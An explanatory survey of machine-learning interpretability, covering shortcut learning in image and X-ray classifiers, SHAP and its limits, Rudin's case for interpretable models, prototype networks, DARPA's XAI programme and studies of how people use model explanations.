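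The deep network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heat maps, because they don't depend on the choice of LRP rule.

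The most famous classifier found to be right for the wrong reason was not a deep network. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the deep network in their comparison did better because it had already learned what animals look like from ImageNet, a larger and more varied dataset.

But the deep network had its own shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the software filled the space at the edges by repeating the border pixels. For photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced an even strip of blue, which the network learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing how the software filled the edges strongly affected the network's output.

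The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. They found it with a second method, spectral relevance analysis, which shrinks the heat maps to a common size, groups similar ones, and flags classes whose maps fall into clearly separate groups. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, it produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in portrait pictures, and tags in landscape pictures. With this method, people don't have to look through thousands of maps, but somebody still has to look at the groups and realise that one is odd.

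### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Relying on the wrong features is more dangerous in a medical system than in a horse detector that relies on copyright tags. In 2020 many researchers reported systems that could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used explanation methods to examine such systems in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), and concluded that they relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. Although the systems looked accurate, they failed in new hospitals.

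The fault lay in the training data. The disease was new and X-rays of it were scarce, so researchers tended to take the positive and negative images from different collections. A network could then get the right answer by recognising the collection. Janizek called this worst-case confounding in an account from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team built a model representative of those in dozens of studies, varied it slightly, and audited hundreds of versions on thousands of X-rays. The problem is therefore unlikely to have been specific to one model.

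DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing a system on data from another hospital isn't enough to catch a shortcut, since the shortcut may work there too. For example, if both hospitals tend to X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a network that relies on the patient's position will do well in both.

Such problems can also be found without explanations. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to test the data instead of the diagnostic model, using classifiers designed to respond to one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If one of these classifiers can tell positive from negative cases, any model could learn the same shortcut. The test can only find shortcuts that someone has thought to build a classifier for. It found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, and none in three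 collections assembled by medical professionals.

A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* attributes this in large part to shortcut learning and says that more data doesn't necessarily help.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Users of LIME must choose how many words to allow and how quickly the weight of a copy should fall with distance. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, replaces these choices with a rule from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to the predictions of classifiers in 2010, in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treating the features of the input as the participants.

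Imagine giving the model its features one at a time and noting how much the output changes as each one arrives. The change depends on the order, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average over all possible orders. For n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. The values always add up to the difference between the output with all the features and the output with none. This is the method that split the credit equally for the smaller of two numbers, where integrated gradients gave it all to one.

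Suppose a model outputs 1 for "complaint" if a letter contains "refund" or "broken", and 0 otherwise. When a letter contains both words, whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each word a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. But a deletion test would give both words a score of zero, because the output stays at 1 when only one of them is deleted.

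Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Shapley values divide the credit for the difference between this letter and an empty one, and deletion shows what would have happened if the sender had left out a word.

Suppose a second model outputs 1 only if both words are present. Whichever word is added first contributes nothing and the other contributes 1, so each again gets 1/2. Someone who sees only the two Shapley values can't tell whether either word is enough or both are necessary, or whether deleting one would change the answer. One response is to score groups of features instead. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that separate scores fail even for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed.

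SHAP also needs a way to run a model with some features missing. A lender's network needs a complete application, so the usual method fills the missing entries with values from other applicants and averages the results. This can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Drawing only values that fit the known entries avoids this, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which that version gave large scores to completely irrelevant features. The number of subsets is also a problem, since 20 features have over a million. KernelSHAP, the version for arbitrary models, therefore runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, as LIME does, with weights chosen to approximate the Shapley values.

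### Models built to fool the explanation

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest lender could hide a discriminatory model from a regulator who checks it with LIME or SHAP. Using data on reoffending, crime rates and credit, they built classifiers that judged real cases almost entirely by race or gender. For most of those cases, the explanations ranked a harmless feature as the most important.

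LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because they explain a model using its outputs on altered inputs. These inputs often look unlike any real case, so the model's outputs on them need not match its outputs for real people. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. SHAP's values must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the credit over several features, and race more often stayed near the top of its rankings.

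This deception shows that a clean explanation can't rule out cheating by a company that has a reason to cheat. Because the deception was deliberate, it isn't evidence that explanations of honestly built models are misleading. Researchers are still working on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). But a regulator with the lender's actual decisions could catch these particular classifiers without any explanation method, by comparing refusal rates across races.

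### Shortcuts nobody suspected

In the wolf and husky test, almost half the students had thought of snow before they saw an explanation. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a harder test, of whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The researchers trained networks to rely on artefacts they had added to the images, then tried several kinds of explanation. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know about the artefact in advance, especially when it was something like a blurred background, which a heat map can't point to as an object. Some attribution methods also wrongly suggested that a network was using an artefact.

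The strip of blue beside the aeroplanes fits this result. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed it, though they had the right heat maps and were experts looking for this kind of fault.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a user can tell from attribution scores alone how a model would respond to a change in one feature. For example, an applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, or a radiologist whether a watermark affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau's theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

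A model with one input shows the difficulty. Suppose the input is income, the baseline is 0 and the applicant has an income of 0.6. Completeness requires the score for income to be f(0.6) − f(0), regardless of the model's output at other incomes. In one model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 at the applicant's income and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0 to 0.7 at an income of 0.4, then falls to 0.5 at the applicant's income and keeps falling. Income gets a score of 0.5 in both, but a pay rise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second. The same construction extends to models with many inputs by linearity.

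In general, suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income". Let specificity be the user's chance of recognising the first kind and sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any way of reading the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always giving the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other, so the scores are no better than guessing under any interpretation.

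The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values the user is asking about, as a black image or an ordinary set of training data normally does. The second is that the family of possible models includes ones that behave one way inside that range and are piecewise linear, with a few pieces, outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

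The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so it doesn't show whether networks trained on real data behave as badly. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this in two ways. They first took a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, and for a range of baselines, the score's sign indicated the wrong direction for the slope at least a quarter of the time.

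Then they trained networks on five tables of data, including credit applications, and three sets of images. They used each method to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests covered only single pixels, so they are weak evidence about whether a heat map can locate something as large as a copyright tag.

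The result matters because people do read scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. A score of zero isn't enough to justify that conclusion. The refused loan applicant's income scored zero when the baseline was an empty form, although a higher income would have secured the loan.

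Despite the theorem, the scores do show how a model will respond if it is a plain weighted sum. For a sufficiently small change, the ordinary gradient is reliable because it depends only on the model's behaviour around the case, not on the baseline. For larger changes, the user can skip the scores and run the model on many altered inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes for a model whose output can't change faster than its input. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing a watermark's pixels by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. For a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. By the same calculation, a single pixel needs five runs, so the number of runs grows very quickly with the size of the watermark. The user also has to know which pixels to test, and for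 years nobody thought to test the corner of the horse pictures.

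## The pneumonia model and the case for interpretable models

In the mid-1990s, researchers on an American healthcare project wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. They decided not to use their most accurate model because they could not tell what it had learned. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and proposed a kind of model whose errors a doctor could find and correct.

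### The asthma rule

The project compared several methods, and neural networks were the most accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The networks scored 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and were ahead by about 0.02 on another.

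A less accurate method produced if-then rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and a hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

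As with the COVID-19 classifiers, a test at a second hospital could have missed the problem, because that hospital might treat asthmatics the same way. The kind of patient trial London would rely on could have revealed it only by putting asthmatics at risk.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule from the same data, though they did not find it in the networks directly. They knew how to correct it, for instance by retraining without the asthmatic patients. They were more worried about patterns that the networks might have learned but that did not appear in the rules. If pregnant women also received intensive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that they could change by hand.

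### A model made of graphs

Logistic regression adds up a patient's measurements, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and converts the total into a probability. It cannot show that both a very low and a very high temperature are dangerous, unless someone first divides temperature into ranges. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve. Caruana and colleagues used a version called GA2M, which also has terms for pairs of measurements:

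g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability p of death, and g converts it to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for measurement j, and fᵢⱼ is a heat map for measurements i and j. Training fits the curves first, then ranks all pairs by how much they reduce the remaining error and keeps the best. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 heat maps, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs, so 56 graphs show everything it does.

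A doctor can work out a prediction from these graphs. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. An age under 50 subtracts 0.27, and an age of 86 adds 0.35. If all the other terms are zero, the totals are −2.47 and −1.85, or risks of about 8% and 14%.

The graph for asthma showed a lower risk, as the old rule had. A doctor can delete this graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The other predictions stay correct on average, because each graph is centred on zero. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, probably for the same reason. These patterns had gone unnoticed in the 1990s project. A doctor has to judge what the corrected graphs should look like, because the data do not show how these patients would have done at home.

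Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of five methods on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. They also compared them on a second task, predicting which of about 300,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Two of the methods, random forests and LogitBoost, combine many small models and are hard to interpret.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
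| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison leaves out the neural network. Caruana and colleagues state elsewhere that the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, which would put them at roughly 0.86, level with GA2M. Interpretability therefore seems to have required almost no loss of accuracy here, though the networks were two decades old.

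The model for the second task has more than 4,000 terms, so finding something like the asthma rule among its graphs would take far longer than among the first model's 56. It is decomposable but not simulatable, in Lipton's sense. A doctor can still sort the terms by how much they contribute to one patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% chance of returning, the largest contribution came from 40 earlier hospital stays.

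Caruana (2017) later concluded in a talk that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, is not safe to use until an expert can understand and edit it.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) argued that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions wherever they can. Her first premise is that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the black box completely could replace it. If an explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

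An explanation can also match a model's outputs without reflecting how the model produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal record, so the formula could fit the scores well even if COMPAS did not use race.

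Her second premise is that a black box is often unnecessary. She finds that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones when the data are a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past arrests. FICO's 2018 competition required entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable additive model that was just as accurate, and won a prize.

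Interpretable models can also become more accurate because people can correct them. Rudin worked on predicting which manholes in New York needed repair. INFORMS (2026), an association for operations research, reports that the engineers could not understand the black-box models' recommendations. With interpretable models, they could identify mistakes, and accuracy improved.

Rudin has a theoretical reason to expect similar results elsewhere. When data are limited or noisy, many different models fit them about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, after the Japanese film, and argues that a large set probably includes a simple model. In 2018 this was partly a conjecture. In AIhub's August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she said that she and her collaborators had since proved several results of this kind for noisy data.

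If both premises hold, using a black box with an explanation adds risk for no benefit. Rudin suggests the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require companies to report how well an interpretable model performs. The main obstacle may be commercial. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted in Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable* (2026), remarks that nobody will pay for a few conditions that people can apply in their heads.

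Rudin's first premise applies to explanations that imitate the model, such as LIME's weighted sums, but it is too strong if it covers every kind of explanation. "You would have got the loan with an income above 0.57" is exactly true of the two-unit lender, although it leaves out most of the model. Rudin replies that such statements don't help a decision-maker who has to combine the score with facts outside the database. That is a fair point, but it shows that the explanation is incomplete rather than wrong.

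### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's best-known example compares COMPAS, which she says uses more than 130 factors, with these rules:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

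For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found this list in records from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list that minimises

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, a rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS eliminates most of them mathematically and can prove that no other list does better on this measure.

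*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) tested lists of this kind on ten subsets of the data. On average, the lists were right in 66.5% of cases and COMPAS in 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between subsets. Both wrongly predicted an arrest much more often for Black people than for white people, so a readable model was no fairer in this respect.

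But people can argue about rules they can read. A defence lawyer can point out that the first rule applies to every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no criminal record. A judge can see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

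The comparison is weaker evidence against deep learning, because COMPAS is not a neural network. It is opaque because it is secret, and Rudin herself says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. CORELS also had an advantage, because it learned its rule list from records from the same county as the test cases, while experts designed COMPAS without fitting it to those records. The result does show that courts gain little accuracy from a secret score. The pneumonia and FICO cases are better evidence that simple models can match complex ones.

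### Networks that compare pictures

Rudin's claim about accuracy is weakest for images. Deep networks are much more accurate on photographs than simpler models, and a short list of rules about pixels would not help anyone because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. Rudin's answer is to build networks whose reasoning people can follow.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a team that included Rudin, introduced ProtoPNet, which identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 vectors. ProtoPNet also stores ten vectors for each species, called prototypes. It measures the distance d between a prototype and each vector in the grid, and converts the distance into a similarity:

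s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant, so a distance near zero gives a high similarity. For each prototype it keeps the highest similarity in the grid, and a weighted sum of these gives the score for each species. During training, the software replaces every prototype with the nearest vector from a real photograph of the species, so that people can look at the matching patch. One photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 for similarity to a typical head and 4.4 for similarity to a typical wing.

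ProtoPNet adds up these same similarities to make its prediction, so this part of the explanation is faithful by design. Chen and colleagues compared six network designs with and without prototypes on 200 bird species. Prototypes made two designs more accurate and four less accurate. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.0%, which means about a fifth more mistakes.

The first part of ProtoPNet, which produces the vectors, is still an ordinary deep network. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that ProtoPNet can rate two patches as similar even when they don't look similar to a person. When they added noise too faint for people to see, ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach but still named the right species.

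Their second test was more realistic. They compressed the training photographs of half the species, as could happen if the pictures came from different sources. When they gave ProtoPNet uncompressed photographs of those species, its similarity scores dropped sharply and its accuracy fell. ProtoPNet had been using traces of the compression as a shortcut, but its explanations showed only matching parts of birds.

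This is a problem for Rudin's claim that an interpretable model would have revealed one network's reliance on the word "portable" in X-ray images. It might have, because a printed word occupies one patch of the picture, but compression affects the whole picture, and ProtoPNet's explanations did not reveal it. Hoffmann and colleagues still consider prototypes useful, and found that training on altered images improved robustness but reduced accuracy somewhat.

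Other researchers have tried to make the prototypes clearer. In *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (2020), Nauta, Jutte and colleagues explained ProtoPNet's prototypes with a second method after training, which brings back the post-hoc explanation the design was meant to avoid. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), Zhu, Fan and colleagues found that prototypes often repeat the same part of an object. They got more varied prototypes by grouping the internal vectors of large pretrained vision models, so their interpretable classifier depends on an even larger black box.

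Some of the most promising results come from medicine. *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery*, a Duke University dissertation, describes a network that predicts breast cancer up to five years ahead from local differences between the two breasts in a mammogram, and performs nearly as well as the best existing models. The dissertation also describes a way to produce many accurate prototype networks at once, so that users can correct one that relies on a confounding factor. A 2026 paper listed on Duke University's *Cynthia D. Rudin* page applies prototypes to EEG recordings to detect the brief electrical discharges that are a sign of epilepsy.

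### Concept bottleneck models

Another design makes a network describe its input in human terms before it gives an answer. In 2020 Koh and colleagues called this a concept bottleneck model. For an X-ray of a knee, the first part of the model estimates concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second part grades the arthritis from these estimates alone. If the model has missed a bone spur, a doctor can correct that entry, and the grade changes to reflect it. The drawback is that someone must usually label the concepts in the training images.

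The concept scores may also carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. If the model can output any number between 0 and 1 for "bone spurs", the difference between 0.81 and 0.84 could reflect which hospital took the X-ray. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leakage in 2021. Restricting the scores to yes or no reduces it but can make the model less accurate.

### Language models

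Prototypes can work for text when the task is to choose from a fixed set of labels. A classifier could mark a letter as a complaint because it resembles stored complaints. Ximing Wen, a researcher profiled by AIhub, works on prototype models for text classification. A chatbot has no fixed set of answers, so it isn't clear what its prototypes would be.

In her August 2026 interview, Rudin said that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. Some researchers have, however, trained small transformers with mostly zero weights to make them easier to follow. Her proposed ban would therefore not affect language models in tasks where no interpretable model performs as well. She accepts black boxes where errors matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can check the result, such as the outline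 of an organ in a scan. By that standard, a language model could draft a summary for someone who has read the original, but it should not decide who gets a loan.

### The defence of post-hoc explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, compare post-hoc explanations to idealised scientific models, which are literally false but still help people understand. Doctors also rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may differ from how they reached their judgement. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists using AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw heat maps. The heat maps made them more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

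Hatherley and colleagues also argue that a justification can be good even if it wasn't the real reason for a decision. They imagine a manager who cites a lack of money when he turns down a technical upgrade, but who really refuses because he fears for his own position. The lack of money is still a good reason to refuse. They concede, though, that it is a poor guide to action, because finding the money would not change his mind. A loan applicant who acted on an unfaithful explanation could likewise still be refused.

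This defence is most convincing for images, where a simple model of equal accuracy may not exist. The lung study compared AI with heat maps to the same AI without them, so it does not show whether radiologists would have done even better with an interpretable model. Rudin's objection still applies to tabular data, where an equally accurate simple model is often available.

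## DARPA's programme and the tests of explanations on people

Rudin and the defenders of post-hoc explanations disagree partly about what helps a person who has to act on a model's output, and experiments on people can settle some of that disagreement. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme that judged its results by such experiments.

### Why DARPA wanted explanations

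DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Older programs such as MYCIN reasoned with explicit rules and could list their steps, but they cost too much to build and broke down too easily in the real world. Machine learning worked better but was harder to explain.

DARPA expected this to limit what the military could do with AI. An intelligence analyst might have to decide which recommendations to pursue from an algorithm that often raises false alarms. The test operator of an autonomous system has to decide which missions to use it for, including missions its designers never planned. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specified that the user would be an expert in the subject but not in machine learning.

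In its call for proposals, DARPA assumed an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability: deep learning was accurate but hard to explain, while decision trees were easier to explain but less accurate. DARPA wanted to make models easier to explain while keeping their accuracy high. The programme's managers illustrated the trade-off with a graph but labelled it "notional". A year before the call, Caruana's pneumonia model had shown little sign of such a trade-off.

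DARPA suggested three approaches. Teams could modify deep networks to make their internal features easier to understand, or train a second network to write explanations. They could develop interpretable models, such as rule lists. Or they could treat any model as a black box, run experiments on it and infer a simpler approximation. The call gave LIME as an example of this third approach.

### Teams, tasks and measures

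The programme started in May 2017 and ran for four years. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) list eleven teams that built explainable systems. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

Five of the eleven teams worked on data analysis, such as recognising activities in video, and three on autonomous systems, such as simulated drones and players of strategy games. The other three worked on both. The Raytheon BBN team matched individual units in a network to concepts like wheels and handlebars, so that the system could answer that an object was a bicycle because it had both. Texas A&M trained simple models to mimic deep ones, much as Craven and Shavlik had done in 1995. Charles River Analytics added and removed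 concepts from a network's input and built a causal model of the effects.

Gunning and Aha thought it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but held that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps its users. They proposed several measures:

- satisfaction, meaning how clear and useful people rate the explanation;
- the user's mental model, tested for instance by asking what the system will do in a new situation;
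- performance on the task that the system is supposed to support;
- appropriate trust, meaning that the user knows when to rely on the system and when not to.

The ability to find and correct the system's errors counted as extra credit.

DARPA planned to test each system with its explanations, without them, and with only part of them. Comparing the first two conditions would show what the explanations add, and the third would show which parts matter. A fourth group would use the best available system that could not produce explanations. Without that group, a team could make a weak model easy to understand and still report that its explanations had helped.

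### What the managers concluded

In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed the results as the programme ended. About 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision and the rest on their own, for example through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Two parts of the original plan had failed. The teams were supposed to compete on common test problems in the second phase, but the managers decided a wider variety of problems would be more valuable. The psychologists were supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computer model that could predict which explanations would work, but this proved too ambitious and they produced descriptive models instead.

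The managers had changed their minds somewhat about accuracy. They reported evidence that explainability can improve performance, perhaps because having to produce explanations gives a system extra guidance in training, though they did not claim that it always does. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, the programme's last manager, gives an example from Berkeley called guided zoom. It takes a network's initial guesses about a photograph, finds the evidence for each one with a method originally developed for explanation, and compares that evidence with the evidence from the training pictures. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains came from using an explanation method to check the network, and they don't show that anyone understood the network better.

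Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. Turek gives no effect sizes for these findings, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations helped.

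A system from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing similar images from its training data, chosen to best teach the user how it reached its diagnosis. Radiologists could then predict the system's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. This is a good sign that they had learned something about the system itself, because someone relying on medical knowledge alone should predict the condition better, unless the system's answers were easier to guess.

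Gunning and colleagues concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. They also wrote that researchers still lacked established measures of whether an explanation works.

### A price model that people could read

Outside DARPA's programme, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) obtained more exact results in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on apartment prices in New York. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and a model's predicted price.

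The model was a weighted sum. For some participants it used two of the eight facts, the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and for others it used all eight. Half of each group saw the weights, and the other half saw only the prediction. With one exception, the researchers picked apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented, not from how good it was.

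In the first experiment, 1,250 people were divided among these four groups and a fifth group that had no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model went through three steps for each of twelve more. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g the guess about it, u the person's own estimate and a the actual price, the researchers could measure three things:

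- simulation error, |m − g|, which is small if the person understands how the model behaves;
- deviation, |m − u|, which is small if the person follows the model;
- prediction error, |a − u|, which is small if the person ends up with the right price.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly better at guessing its predictions than the other groups. But they didn't follow it any more closely than people followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model did better on average than those without one, but worse than the model alone.

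The last two apartments were included to test whether people would notice a mistake by the model. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without the model estimated its price best, and among those who had it, people who could see the weights did worse than people who couldn't. The other apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Although the $350,000 was shown on their screens, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't.

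A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave nearly the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were especially bad at guessing the model's predictions and also made larger errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers suspected that the numbers had overloaded them.

Two further experiments support this. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

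weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $700,000, sees a prediction of $1,100,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Seeing the weights of the simple model made no meaningful difference to this measure. But people who saw the weights were better at correcting the model's mistakes than those who saw them in the earlier experiments, possibly because they had looked at the apartment before the model could distract them. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared for participants who saw a note saying that an apartment had an unusual layout.

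This also suggests how to reconcile the experiments with Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. An explanation can help if it draws attention to what is odd about a case. With a list of correct weights, users have to notice the oddity themselves and have more to read.

The result is a problem for Rudin's argument, since the formula was fully interpretable and its explanation was exactly faithful, but it doesn't refute her. The participants were online workers pricing one apartment at a time, and the evidence on mistakes comes from two unusual apartments. By contrast, the researchers who found the asthma pattern had studied the pneumonia model's graphs in advance. The apartment experiments show that people may not notice a bad rule while making a decision.

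### Over-reliance

Someone over-relies on a model if they accept its answer when it is wrong and they could have done better, and under-relies on it if they overrule it when it is right. Participants in the apartment experiments made both mistakes. They strayed from the model's good predictions for ordinary apartments, and its bad predictions for unusual apartments made their estimates too high. An explanation that only increased their trust in the model would have reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance.

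A study in which people do better with explanations is easy to misread, because they can improve without understanding the model. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 80 cases out of 100. A user who overrules it at random in a fifth of the cases will, on average, spoil 16 right answers and correct 4 wrong ones, leaving 68 right. If the user sees explanations and stops overruling the model, the total rises to 80. An instruction to copy the model would have produced the same gain.

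To beat the model, the user has to overrule it selectively. Someone who corrects 10 of its 20 mistakes and spoils only 5 of its 80 right answers will get 85 out of 100. To show that an explanation helped people use their judgement, a study should therefore report how often they followed the model when it was right and when it was wrong, and compare their results with the model's own. In the lung study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, the radiologists with heat maps became more selective in this way. They knew enough to judge the highlighted area for themselves, which may be why they did better than the people pricing apartments.

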